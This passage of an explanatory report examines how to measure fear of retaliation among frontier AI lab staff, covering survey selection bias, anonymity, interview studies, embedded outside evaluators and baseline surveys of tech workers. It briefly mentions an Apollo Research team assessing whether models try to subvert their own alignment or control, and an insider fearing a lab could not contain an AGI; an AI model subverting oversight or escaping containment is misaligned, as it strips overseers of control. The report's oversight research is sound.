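Pollsters often try to correct for this by weighting the answers. If researchers make up 40% of a lab but 80% of the respondents, each researcher's answer counts for less. This corrects the mix of jobs, but it doesn't correct for frightened researchers being more likely to answer than calm ones. Dominitz and Manski show that weighting cannot narrow the bounds when nothing is known about the people who didn't respond.

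### Meng's identity

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng found an exact expression for how much damage selection does. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows that for any sample, random or not,

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here the error is the survey result minus the true share, and f is the share of staff who answered. The standard deviation, σ, measures how divided the staff are. It is zero if everyone feels the same and largest if they split evenly. The correlation, ρ, is between whether an employee answered and whether they are afraid, taken across all 5,000 employees. It is positive if frightened people are more likely to answer and negative if they are less likely to.

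With 100 replies, f is 0.02, so the middle term is √(0.98/0.02), or 7. For a trait that 30% of people have, σ is √(0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.46. A correlation of 0.05 then gives an error of 0.05 × 7 × 0.46, or about 16 percentage points.

Meng also converts this into an effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen people who would give an equally large error on average. It equals f/(1 − f) divided by ρ². For the lab, a correlation of 0.05 gives 0.0204/0.0025, so the 100 volunteers are equivalent to about eight randomly chosen employees.

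Meng warns against dismissing a correlation of 0.05 between answering and being afraid as negligible. When only 2% of people answer, the correlation can't go above about 0.22, even if every respondent is afraid. A random sample of 100 people from this lab would typically produce a correlation of about 0.014 by chance. The survey that finds 60% has a correlation of 0.094, so its 100 replies give an estimate about as accurate as two random replies would. The survey that finds 15% has a correlation of −0.047, which makes its estimate about as accurate as one from nine random replies.

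Response rates are easier to picture than correlations, and *Addressing selection bias and measurement error in COVID-19 case count data* (2020) has a formula that connects the two. Substituting it into Meng's identity shows that the error equals the gap between the two groups' response rates multiplied by p(1 − p)/f, where p is the true share and f is the share of staff who answered. At the lab that multiplier is 0.21/0.02, or 10.5, so each percentage point of difference in response rates shifts the result by 10.5 points. If half the staff had answered, the multiplier would be 0.42. A high response rate doesn't guarantee that the two groups answer equally often, but it makes any difference between them matter much less.

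Elections can show whether selection this strong happens, because the votes are counted. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) applied Meng's method to a 2024 survey of 60,000 American adults, before the final weighting that uses the election result. The organisers had already matched respondents to the adult population on traits such as gender and race. Even so, the 99 replies from North Dakota estimated Donald Trump's share of the vote only about as accurately as 14 random replies would have. The 88 from Wyoming were equivalent to about 17 random replies, and California's 4,035 to 13. An effective sample of eight is therefore plausible for an open link with no matching.

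Chooi used correlations from 2016 to correct the 2024 figures, which cut the typical error for Trump from 13 points to 5. Nobody can do this for a frontier lab, because no later count shows how many employees were afraid. Nor can anyone calculate the correlation between answering and being afraid from the replies alone, since everybody in the sample answered.

### When the answers themselves are wrong

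Meng's identity assumes that every reply comes from a real employee and is accurate. Impostors, unanswered questions, badly worded questions and fear of exposure each add a separate error.

If ten outsiders find the link and all claim to be afraid, the survey result that should be 15% becomes 23%. One angry person filling in the form ten times would have the same effect. The other survey's result rises less, from 60% to 64%, because most of its respondents already say they are afraid.

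Skipped questions usually bias the result in the opposite direction, making fear look less common. If 20 of the 60 frightened respondents in a sample of 100 leave the question about retaliation blank, the share reporting fear falls from 60% to 50%. If they answer "no" instead, it falls to 40%. A sponsor can count the blanks but can't tell a false "no" from a true one.

Wording as loose as Movchan's can shift the result just as much. If it leads a quarter of the 85 calm respondents to say yes, the result rises from 15% to 36%. This is closer to the true figure, but only because the wording error partly cancels another error, and readers could not tell that from the result.

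At a 2% response rate, a safety team of 50 people would send in about one reply, and publishing results by team would reveal that person's answer. A careful sponsor therefore withholds results for any group with fewer than a minimum number of respondents, often around ten. The survey then can't report separately on the people most likely to see a dangerous test result, and some of them will have realized this before deciding whether to answer.

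### Anonymity and verification

Any anonymous survey of lab staff has to confirm that each respondent works at the lab and answered only once, which is hard to do without some link between the reply and the person.

An open link with no questions about identity offers the most anonymity and the least verification. AIWI's survey, with its optional questions and indirect checks, is closer to this design than to a company's own survey, which staff reach through their work accounts. A company survey allows the most verification because the company knows exactly who is eligible, but it offers the least anonymity, since employees have to trust the company not to check who gave which answers.

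Single-use codes are a reasonable compromise. An outside administrator sends one to each of the 5,000 employees, ticks off the codes as people use them and stores the answers separately. The administrator then knows that Dana, the engineer whose manager let her complaint drop, has replied, but not what she wrote. However, Dana can't check that the administrator keeps her answers separate. A cryptographic method called a blind signature would reduce the need for trust by letting the administrator certify a code without being able to recognise it later. Even then, a distinctive complaint in a comment box could identify her.

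Background questions involve the same trade-off, since the answers that show whether respondents resemble the workforce can also identify one of them.

A sponsor that has to choose between verification and anonymity should probably give up some verification first. In the worked example, a 1.4-point gap between response rates lowered the result by 15 points, and ten impostors then raised it by 8. Many employees have a reason to keep quiet, and few people have a reason to impersonate them. This would change if somebody posted the survey link on a large forum, where a few hundred false replies could swamp 100 real ones.

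### What volunteers can establish

If 60 employees honestly report that they fear retaliation, at least 60 people at the lab fear it, whatever the rest of the staff think. If the company has said that its staff feel free to raise concerns, these replies show that this is not true of everyone, and a safety director might reasonably want to act on far fewer.

Volunteers can also describe what they fear. One clear account of a manager hinting that a complaint could affect someone's next share grant shows that this can happen, and the company can then forbid it. Several such accounts from different teams would suggest that the problem isn't limited to one bad manager, but they wouldn't show how common it is.

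Rankings of the reasons employees give for not raising concerns deserve more suspicion. If 40 respondents mention fear and 20 mention futility, fear may not be twice as common among the staff. Employees who think complaining changes nothing may also see no point in filling in a questionnaire, so these surveys probably miss many of them.

A sponsor can learn a little more by running an experiment among the 100 volunteers. It could ask a randomly chosen half the follow-up question about certainty of no reprisal, and the other half the question about certainty of action. The comparison would be fair for these volunteers, but with 50 people in each half, its margin of error would be about 20 percentage points.

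### Designs that would do better

A better survey begins with a sampling frame, the list of everyone who could have been asked. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, had one for a survey of experts at labs, universities and civil society groups. *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, reports that 51 of the 92 people invited in 2023 replied (55.4%). The researchers registered their plan in advance and published their questions and data, except for details that could identify anyone.

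Because the numbers of experts invited (92) and responding (51) are public, a reader can calculate worst-case bounds. Several safety practices had the support of 98% of respondents. If that means 50 of the 51, then between 54% and 99% of the 92 supported each practice. So even if every expert who didn't respond would have objected, a majority of those invited were in favor. A reader can't calculate such bounds for Movchan's 82%.

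The researchers chose the 92 people in the GovAI sample for their expertise, so the result does not describe lab staff in general. The survey's subject was also safer to discuss than retaliation. Schuett and colleagues name 33 participants who agreed to be listed, including several from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. Few people would agree to be named in a survey about fear of retaliation.

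At the hypothetical lab, 100 replies would be far more informative if the survey sampled from a full staff list. Suppose an administrator picks 125 employees at random from the list and follows up until 100 answer, of whom 30 are afraid. If none of the other 25 are afraid, the share among the 125 is 24%, and if all of them are, it is 44%. Allowing for sampling error widens the range to roughly 17% to 53%, which is still broad but much narrower than 1.2% to 99.2% for the same number of replies.

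The administrator should be independent of the lab and of groups that campaign on the subject. Before the survey begins, it should agree to publish the response rate and the number of people who skipped each question. It can also test for selection by sending extra reminders to a random half of those invited. If the extra replies come mostly from frightened people, frightened people were less likely to reply without the extra reminders. Chooi cites work by Bailey that uses random variation in who responds to calculate Meng's correlation.

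Repeating the survey would help show whether fear is rising or falling, but only if each result includes the response rate. For example, the lab whose survey found 60% might then dismiss several critics. The share of staff who are afraid might rise from 30% to 50%, and greater caution might cut the share of them who answer the next survey from 4% to 1%. If other staff responded at the same rate as before, the survey would get about 54 replies and find that 47% were afraid. The company could then announce a 13-point improvement in a year when 1,000 more people had become afraid, and only the drop from 100 replies to 54 would suggest that something was wrong.

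Indirect questions address a different problem, which is that some people answer but don't dare to tell the truth. In a list experiment, the administrator randomly splits respondents into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I cycle to work" and "I have changed teams this year". The other sees the same four plus a fifth: "I have kept quiet about a safety concern because I feared the consequences." Respondents say only how many statements are true of them, so nobody has to admit to keeping quiet. If the average is 1.9 in the group with four statements and 2.2 in the group with five, the difference of 0.3 means that about 30% have kept quiet out of fear.

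This protection makes the estimate much less precise, because the harmless statements add a lot of random variation. If individual counts typically vary by about one, a list experiment with 100 replies has a margin of error of about 39 percentage points. Reducing that to 10 would take around 1,500 replies, almost a third of the lab. The protection also fails for anyone to whom all five statements apply, so the harmless ones should be chosen so that they are rarely all true of the same person. The method does nothing for people too frightened to open the survey. It would suit a lab-wide survey with a good response rate, but it would be close to useless for a small group of volunteers.

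### Could outside reviewers run the survey?

Most of these improvements need the lab's cooperation, since only the lab has a complete list of its staff. Outside reviewers who already have access to the lab are therefore an obvious choice to run such a survey.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) discusses reviews in which an independent party checks whether a lab follows its own safety framework, the document that sets out how it will manage severe risks. The paper lists staff interviews as possible evidence and suggests anonymous surveys as one way to help staff speak more freely. It also mentions earlier research suggesting that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not shared with senior management.

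Their candidate reviewers include the large accounting firms, law firms and evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. They rate the evaluators highly on knowledge of AI but low on experience of compliance reviews, and think law firms are skilled at interviewing. Their criteria don't include survey research, but they discuss arrangements in which one reviewer subcontracts work to specialists, and a survey company could be one of those specialists.

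Staff may censor themselves with reviewers for much the same reasons as with anyone else. Homewood and colleagues mention fear of retaliation, doubt that anything will change, the wish to keep a high salary and worries about confidentiality agreements. They add a group incentive, citing a study in which people acted dishonestly together when they stood to share a reward. Shares in a lab are such a reward, so a team that expects a successful launch to raise their value may agree, perhaps without discussing it, to keep its doubts from the reviewer. Private interviews would not necessarily break such an agreement. The company also has a legal reason to discourage frankness, because a review showing that it knew about a danger and did nothing could help someone sue it for negligence.

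The labs have begun to give outside reviewers access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". It argues that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, which would remove one of the pressures that staff face. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

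OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on the company's alignment evaluations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. These arrangements assess models and safeguards, and asking engineers whether they are afraid of their managers would extend them considerably.

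One of OpenAI's conditions would be especially awkward for a survey. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as explaining that it cannot publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This is workable for technical facts. If Dana worked under such terms and told an assessor that the company had published her test result under the wrong model version, the assessor could compare the files, but would have none to check if she said she was afraid to complain again. A survey of fear consists entirely of what employees say, so if the condition covered questionnaires, OpenAI could in effect decide whether the results were published.

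Anthropic's arrangement looks more promising, though it has difficulties too. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that embedded evaluators should verify adherence to safety practices and report incidents. A staff survey would fit that description fairly well. METR has already interviewed "key employees" at Anthropic as part of the evidence for a 2025 review of one of the company's risk reports, although key employees are not a random sample and probably have less to fear than junior ones. But according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, and the METR team works in Anthropic's offices on equipment that Anthropic supplies. A survey about retaliation should not use that equipment to collect or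 handle answers.

Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to be a real check on it, and that METR's authority lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Those ties may matter more in a confidential interview than in a model test, where other people can examine the method. An employee who has seen the interviewer at a party with her manager might reasonably hide her concerns.

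A reviewer could avoid some of these problems by having an outside company run the survey and never seeing individual answers. The lab would supply the staff list, and the reviewer would check that no team was missing. Before anyone knew the result, all three would agree in writing that the survey company could publish the totals. If a lab refused, Apollo's terms with OpenAI would be a useful precedent. They let Apollo say publicly when OpenAI declines to attest to something and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions.

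## Interviews with lab staff and AI engineers

No outside reviewer appears to have surveyed staff at a frontier lab about fear of retaliation and willingness to raise safety concerns, so much of what outsiders know about why staff keep quiet comes from interviews. An interviewer can ask an employee what she means by "risky", or what happened to the last person who complained. But interviews take time, so researchers do few of them, and most of the people they interview were already willing to talk.

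### Who the interviewees were

The earliest interviews date from before March 2024, when the company Gladstone AI published a report, commissioned by the US State Department, on the national security risks of advanced AI. Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, wrote that Gladstone had spoken to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. He doesn't say how many of the experts were lab employees, though there must have been at least four and may have been many more. He also doesn't explain how Gladstone found these people or what it asked them.

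By the summer of 2025, AIWI had interviewed current and former frontier lab staff, including contractors, whom the invitation to its later survey doesn't mention. AIWI describes the results on *AI Companies*, the web page of its campaign for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies. It doesn't say there how many people it interviewed, what it asked them or how it found them.

The University of Manchester study *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers* (Vlasceanu and Collins, 2026) covers a broader group, drawing on interviews with AI and software engineers at startups, large technology companies, financial firms and universities. The university's press release, *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), also lists semiconductor manufacturing. Neither the paper's abstract nor the press release gives the number of interviewees or mentions a frontier lab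 by name, though "large technology companies" could include one.

Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu analysed 22 in-depth interviews with people who promote "responsible AI" within large technology companies, often on top of their formal jobs. Two of the three authors work at Microsoft, which probably helped them understand how such companies work but may also make them reluctant to embarrass the industry.

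According to PyTorchKR, members of the union United Tech & Allied Workers (UTAW) conducted the *AI Workers' Inquiry* through workshops in August and September 2026, held in person and by video. Participants interviewed each other in pairs, choosing the questions that interested them from a shared list. The whole group then discussed what had come up while a facilitator took notes. The name comes from a 100-item questionnaire that Karl Marx published for French workers in 1880, and the aim is for workers to investigate their own conditions instead of being studied by someone else.

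UTAW's *Tech Workers Inquiry*, the union's own description of the inquiry, says that it draws on people who "build, deploy, manage, evaluate and use" generative AI, which includes many whose employers have never trained a model. Frontier lab researchers took part, but the union has not published the number of participants or a breakdown by job, so it is unclear how many there were. The inquiry is about how AI is changing work, and its main conclusion concerns workload, so it is a poor source on whether lab researchers feel able to dissent. The workshop format is also a limitation, because a researcher at a small lab may be recognisable to everyone present once she describes her job. Participants also chose their own questions, so a topic could be missing from the notes simply because nobody picked it.

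In the table, "not given" means that the published description of the study does not include the information.

| Interviews | Number of people | Frontier lab staff among them | How they were found | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstone AI, 2024 | More than 200 experts | Staff of four labs; number not given | Not given | National security risks of advanced AI |
| AIWI, 2025 | Not given | All, current or former | Not given | Internal reporting systems |
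| Manchester, 2026 | Not given | None identified | Not given | Ethical concerns and what stops engineers acting on them |
| Duran and colleagues | 22 | Not given | Not given | How advocates promote responsible AI |
| UTAW, 2026 | Not given | Some researchers; number not given | Union workshops | How AI is changing work |

### Losing influence

According to Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, who co-wrote the report, many of the people who shared concerns in the company's interviews thought going public would probably end their ability to influence important decisions at their lab. This reason for silence is distinct from fear of punishment and from a belief that speaking up is useless.

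Suppose Dana, the engineer whose lab published her test result under the wrong model version, thinks that going to the press has a 30% chance of getting the error corrected and would certainly end her influence. If she stays, she thinks she has a 10% chance each year of changing some equally important decision. Over four years, the chance that she changes at least one is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, so staying looks slightly better.

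That argument is respectable but flawed, because Dana can repeat the calculation when the next problem comes up and get the same answer, provided she still expects to stay for another four years. She could keep postponing for her whole career. The result also depends on her estimate of her own influence, which she has reasons to exaggerate, including the shares that vest while she stays. If the true figure is 3% a year, her chance over four years is only about 11%, and going public would have been a much better choice.

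An interviewer would struggle to tell how much of Dana's reluctance comes from strategy and how much from money. "I can do more good from the inside" is more comfortable to say to a stranger than "I would lose my equity", and both may be true. Harris's account is therefore good evidence that lab staff think about influence, but weaker evidence that influence decides what they do.

Employees can also lose influence without anyone retaliating. Dana's colleagues might stop telling her things because they no longer trust her to keep them private, and a ban on retaliation could hardly make them confide in her. A confidential route to someone outside the company would be more useful because she could use it and keep her position. Gladstone seems to have provided one, more or less by accident. Harris told Perrigo that the project had served as a "de-facto clearing house" for the concerns of frontier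 researchers. These employees were unwilling to go public but did talk to authors working for the State Department, so a survey that asked only about public disclosure would have missed their willingness to speak privately.

#### What they said, and who chose it

One person was worried about what the report called their lab's "lax approach to safety", which came from a desire not to slow its work on more powerful systems. Another feared that their lab could not contain an artificial general intelligence (a system that could do most tasks at least as well as a human), even though the lab expected to build one soon. According to the report, many technical staff privately thought their labs' security was too weak to stop a sophisticated attacker from stealing their models. A person with "direct knowledge" of one lab, who may not have been an employee, thought it was gaming its safety evaluations.

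The authors selected these excerpts, and Perrigo does not report how they chose them. They argued in their report that the government should act on serious risks, and alarming testimony supported that argument better than reassuring testimony would have. Harris described the researchers who brought their concerns to Gladstone as "not convinced" that their organisations would avoid catastrophe, and more confident researchers would have had less reason to come forward. The excerpts may still be accurate, but nobody can use them to estimate how many lab employees agreed.

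The authors left out the names of the labs and the individuals to protect their sources. This was probably necessary, but it makes the claims hard to check. The lax lab and the lab with poor containment could be the same company, and a lab that had fixed its problems could not show that the criticism was about another lab. None of the four companies had responded to Perrigo by the time he published.

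Harris also observed that the people who follow the risks most closely are often the most concerned. He seems to see this as a sign that the concern is well founded, and it may be. But people who were already worried are more likely to choose jobs that involve following the risks, so the same pattern would appear even if those jobs taught them nothing alarming.

### The risk of asking

A large share of the insiders AIWI interviewed, across several organisations, did not know about their company's internal whistleblowing system or did not understand it. One employee's comment suggests that a reminder email may not be enough to solve this. The employee, quoted by AIWI, says they are not well informed about the procedures and that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly".

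AIWI has been inconsistent about where this quotation comes from. Its campaign page credits an "anonymous AI insider survey" for both this quotation and the one about "subtle, indirect consequences", which Wilson and colleagues also attribute to a survey. Elsewhere, AIWI has presented both as things insiders told it in conversation. Both probably come from the OAISIS/Third Opinion survey. Wilson and colleagues' account agrees with the campaign page, which treats the interviews as separate evidence, and the remark about discomfort is in brackets, which suggests it was typed rather than spoken. If so, the interviews support the finding about awareness but contribute no quotations to it. The same people may have taken part in both the survey and the interviews, which would make the two sources less independent than they look.

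The most specific detail seems to come from a conversation. At least one former insider told AIWI that their manager would automatically have learned of it if they had taken training on internal whistleblowing. There may be an innocent explanation, since many companies use training software that notifies managers of every course their staff complete, but the effect on a nervous employee would be the same.

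Suppose a lab has 1,000 staff, five of whom are thinking about reporting a problem. If the training is optional and those five attend along with five curious colleagues, a manager who sees the attendance list can infer a 50% chance that any given person on it is considering a report. If all 1,000 have to attend, the chance is one in 200, and the list is useless for finding potential whistleblowers. The lab could remove the risk by making the training compulsory and sending the policy to everyone, so that nobody has to ask for it.

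Most respondents to the OAISIS/Third Opinion survey did not know whether their company had a whistleblowing policy. If asking about the policy marks someone as a possible troublemaker, some employees don't know because they are afraid to ask. A survey could separate them from those who don't know for other reasons by asking whether they would feel comfortable asking about the policy.

AIWI also says that some employees suspect a report would be a trap. They see the channel itself as part of the threat, so a promise of no retaliation from the company that runs it is unlikely to help. However, AIWI has said that it came away from its conversations with an "okay" impression of the system at one or more of the companies it was following. This deserves some weight, since AIWI has little to gain from praising a lab.

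Company policies on raising concerns have also changed since these conversations. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's new policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. Anthropic has published a policy for reporting breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI found the relationship between this reporting policy and the company's others "a bit confusing", and an engineer reading it for the first time may too.

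#### Why subtle reprisals are hard to recognise

The subtle consequences that one employee expected would be difficult to recognise even after they had happened. Suppose that missing an important meeting, getting a mediocre review, receiving a smaller share grant and moving to a duller project each happen to 20% of staff in a given year, for ordinary reasons and independently of one another. Then 59% of employees will experience at least one of them that year (1 − 0.8⁴), whether or not they have complained. An employee who gets a mediocre review after reporting a problem therefore learns almost nothing about whether the two are connected.

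Three or more disappointments in a year would be much more suspicious, because only about 3% of staff would have that many by chance. Even then, the employer could reply that disappointments are not independent, since someone doing badly at her job may well have several. A manager who wanted to punish a critic could also stop after one or two.

Researchers could get around some of this by asking all staff whether each of the four things had happened to them in the past year and, separately, whether they had raised a concern. Respondents would not have to guess at a manager's motives. If 40% of people who had raised a concern got a smaller share grant, compared with 20% of everyone else, that would be evidence of a pattern that no individual could have detected. It would not prove retaliation, since people who raise concerns may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

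### Work that nobody rewards

The engineers in the Manchester study easily identified ethical problems. According to the University of Manchester, they mentioned inaccurate outputs, unfair automated decisions, systems that are hard to explain and automated judgement in matters that could seriously affect people's lives. Many described safeguards they wanted to introduce but could not. One participant thought that all the concerns were valid and that "none of them get raised".

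Vlasceanu and Collins call this "ethical awareness without ethical agency" and report that it applied to every participant, whatever their experience, specialism or type of company. They used grounded theory, in which researchers build categories from the interviews instead of testing a hypothesis they started with. Researchers label passages, compare the labels and look for a central idea that connects them. Because they look for an idea that fits the whole set of interviews, it isn't very surprising that theirs applies to every participant, and this makes the finding a different kind of claim from a poll result of 100%.

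The paper's abstract lists five mechanisms that stop awareness from affecting outcomes, and none of them is punishment. Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the research, does say in the press release that participants described organisations "where raising concerns costs you professionally", but that phrase alone doesn't show that the study found widespread retaliation.

Responsibility is fragmented, and an engineer who works on one component may be so far from the final system's users that any harm to them seems like another team's problem. Companies also rely on tools and checkboxes to handle ethics, so a completed form replaces judgement. Leaders reward speed over rigour, and commercial pressure gradually wears down the ethical motivation people had when they joined. Finally, companies ask engineers to make ethical judgements that nobody has trained them to make.

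Under these conditions, raising concerns can hurt an engineer's career even if every manager behaves impeccably. Suppose two engineers each work 40 hours a week, and one of them spends eight of those hours on checks nobody asked for. She finishes about 20% less of the work her company counts, so her colleague gets the promotion. She might reasonably tell a survey that speaking up is risky, even though nobody retaliated against her. If she sued under California's law for frontier AI staff, the company could probably show that it would have treated anyone with her output the same way.

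A remedy would have to change what the company rewards. The company could, for example, count safety checks as part of engineers' output or give engineers time to do them. Vlasceanu and Collins similarly think that more ethics courses will not solve the problem, because the engineers already know what they ought to do.

It is uncertain how well this applies to frontier labs. The labs employ people specifically to look for dangerous behaviour in models, so lack of training is probably a smaller problem there, at least on safety teams. But the reward for speed may be greater, and the Gladstone interviewee who complained of a lab unwilling to slow down gave much the same account as the Manchester engineers. The labs also risk treating safety tests as checkboxes. In Dana's case, the published safety report would include a test result that satisfied anyone checking that the company had tested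 its model, even though the result was for a different version.

PyTorchKR mentions testimony from the UTAW inquiry that points to further pressures. Some workers said their employers treat token use, roughly the amount of text an employee has an AI model process, as a measure of performance. Others said that AI now generates code faster than people can check it. If that is also true inside frontier labs, people will notice fewer problems, and employees' willingness to report them will matter less than it used to.

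#### People who keep trying

Duran and colleagues give a more hopeful picture than the Manchester study. They studied the communication strategies of responsible AI advocates in large technology companies, and report that the work moves forward despite tensions with business goals because committed advocates keep pushing it. Speaking up here is a long effort at persuasion rather than a single report, and few surveys of whistleblowing would detect it.

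The two studies are compatible because their interviewees differed. The Manchester team interviewed engineers in general, while Duran and colleagues interviewed people who had taken on responsible AI work and were still doing it. An engineer who tried this work for a year, got nowhere and went back to her ordinary job could appear in the Manchester sample but would be unlikely to count as an advocate in the other study. Although their study is the hopeful one, Duran and colleagues describe much of this work as invisible and additional to people's formal roles. A company that depends on such volunteers may lose its safeguards when one of them burns out or changes jobs.

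### Favourable ratings and later concerns

A September 2026 field study at a consulting firm paired ratings with interviews. In 20% to 41% of sessions, participants gave a favourable rating but later raised a substantive concern. This is some evidence that people answer differently on a form than in an interview, and if they do, the results of tick-box surveys should be interpreted carefully.

Those percentages are shares of all sessions, so the share of favourable ratings that came with a concern must be at least as high. If 80% of sessions had received a favourable rating, for instance, that share would have been between 25% and 51%. Anyone looking only at the ratings would have counted 80% of sessions as successes, even though up to about half of those came with a serious reservation.

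The favourable ratings may have been honest. A person can be satisfied overall and still have an important concern, and a single rating can't capture both. The same problem could arise with a statement such as "I feel able to raise concerns at work". An engineer might agree because she argues freely with her manager about code, deadlines and hiring, even though she would never bring up the topic that matters most, perhaps the safety of the next model.

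The interviews may also have prompted some of the concerns. If an interviewer asks whether anything was unsatisfactory, most people will try to be helpful and think of something. A low bar for what counts as "substantive" would raise the figure further. So a concern raised in an interview doesn't show that the rating was wrong.

The comparison with frontier labs is weak. The consultants rated individual sessions, while a survey on retaliation asks people about their employer, who controls their pay. Criticizing a session probably carries little risk. A lab employee who is too frightened to tick "disagree" on a form may be just as frightened of an interviewer, who can hear her voice and may see her face. The gap between ratings and interviews could therefore be smaller at a lab, because staff might hide their concerns in both. It could also be larger, if the interviewer is an outsider she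 trusts and the form comes from her own company. The study's percentages should not be used to correct a survey of lab staff.

A survey should ask about raising particular topics with particular people instead of relying on a general statement, and it should follow each rating with an open question such as "Is there anything you would hesitate to raise?" Many people will leave the open question blank, but the answers from those who don't may be more informative than the ratings.

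### From reasons to numbers

Interviews turned up two issues that few survey writers would have thought to include. One is whether managers learn who attends whistleblowing training, and the other is whether staff keep quiet to protect their influence over later decisions. Surveys can now ask about both.

Even a small set of interviews is good at finding common problems. If a problem affects 10% of staff and researchers interview 22 people at random, the chance that at least one interviewee has experienced it is 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%. If it affects 2% of staff, the chance is about 36%. These figures are upper limits on the chance that the interviews reveal the problem, because interviewees also have to recognise it and be willing to mention it. Threats may therefore occur even if nobody in a small study describes being threatened.

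Using interviews to estimate the share of staff affected is much harder. If five out of 20 interviewees describe a subtle reprisal, that doesn't show that about a quarter of employees have suffered one, because interviewees select themselves much as survey respondents do. Anyone who books an interview through AIWI's current survey will have volunteered twice, first for the survey and then for the interview. Researchers also often find more interviewees by asking the first ones for introductions, which tends to lead to friends with similar experiences.

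The difficulty comes mainly from how researchers choose their interviewees, and a lab could fix it by combining a survey with interviews. Suppose 800 employees say in a company survey that they feel able to raise concerns. The lab could use the survey form to invite a random one in 20 of them, or 40 people, to a confidential interview with an outsider. If all 40 accepted and 12 described a serious concern they had kept to themselves out of fear, the estimate for the 800 would be 30%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. That is roughly 130 to 350 people whom the survey had counted as comfortable speaking up.

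Some of the 40 would certainly decline, and the lab would have to publish how many did. An interview is also less anonymous than a form. The interviewer may well learn who the person is, and a manager who was there may recognise any account detailed enough to be useful. Gladstone dealt with this by removing the names of the labs. A company interviewing its own staff can't do that, so the outsider would have to keep the individual accounts and give the company only the totals and a general description of the reasons.

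## Surveys of tech workers and other employees as a baseline

Suppose a well-conducted survey finds that 40% of a frontier lab's staff would be too afraid of the consequences to report a problem. To know whether the lab is worse than an ordinary insurance company, someone would have to ask insurance company employees the same question. Researchers call the result from the wider workforce a baseline.

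Whether a lab's result looks unusual can depend on which survey question it is compared with. Outten & Golden's *Trust @Work* (2026) reports a survey of 1,051 employed American adults, which the law firm commissioned in November 2025. In that survey, 33% said fear of negative consequences would prevent them from reporting issues at work, but only 10% said they did not feel comfortable voicing concerns or dissent without fear of retaliation. The lab's 40% would be slightly above the first figure and four times the second, although the same people answered both questions.

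This gap is too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error is about 3 points. It may be partly because 17% gave a neutral answer to the question about comfort, while the published results for the other question show no neutral group, only a split of 33% and 67%. Counting the neutral answers as discomfort would raise the 10% to 27%. Outten & Golden, which represents whistleblowers, gives the 33% much more prominence than the 10%.

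### People who work in technology

Only one of these surveys has separate figures for people working on AI, and it is more than seven years old. Doteveryone, a British think tank that promoted responsible technology, had the polling company Ipsos MORI question 1,010 UK tech workers online in February and March 2019. *People, Power and Technology* (Miller and Coldicutt, 2019) reports that 28% of them, and 59% of those working in AI, had experienced a decision about a technology at work that they felt could have negative consequences for people or society.

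The two figures are unusually easy to compare because they come from the same questionnaire, given in one country over the same ten days. The report does not give the number of AI workers behind the 59%, but even with only 50, the margin of error would be about 14 points, too small to explain the gap. British AI workers in 2019 therefore probably saw more decisions that troubled them, or were quicker to notice the possible harm. The survey predates ChatGPT by more than three years, so "working in AI" meant something rather different from building a frontier model.

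Of the 287 people who had experienced such a decision, 51% told Doteveryone they had spoken to colleagues about it, 47% had spoken to a manager or HR, and 29% had reported their concerns to an external body. Only 10% had done nothing. The 29% is surprisingly high if it refers to regulators, but Miller and Coldicutt do not say what counted as an external body. They also report no question about fear, so the survey cannot show why the 10% did nothing.

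Of the AI workers who reported a concern, 93% said they got a satisfactory resolution, compared with 79% of all tech workers who reported one. Yet 27% of the AI workers who had seen a troubling decision left their company as a result, compared with 18% overall. At most 7% of these AI workers can have reported a concern without getting a satisfactory resolution, so at least 20% either left without reporting anything or left despite a satisfactory resolution. These percentages may be based on very few people. Still, if some people resign instead of complaining, a lab that surveys only its current staff will miss them.

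#### Developers in the Bay Area

Miklian and Hoelscher (2025), in *A New Digital Divide?*, studied a group that is probably more like frontier lab staff. In mid-2024, a research firm surveyed 421 software developers in Silicon Valley and the wider Bay Area by smartphone. Their median age was about 30, and 60% worked at companies with more than 1,000 employees. Over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company.

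When asked what they would do if they felt pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for example by creating a security feature that could be used for surveillance, 74% of respondents said they would still implement it and 26% said they would refuse or escalate the issue. In *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer*, Holloway-Brown (2026) took this to mean that most engineers "would turn a blind eye".

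The 26% who would refuse to build the feature is too low a baseline for willingness to raise concerns. The paper mentions "I would do it without significant objection" as one possible answer, so the other 74% seems to include people who would object first and then build it anyway. Refusing an instruction is also a bigger step than reporting a worry. Miklian and Hoelscher call their results exploratory because their sample was not random.

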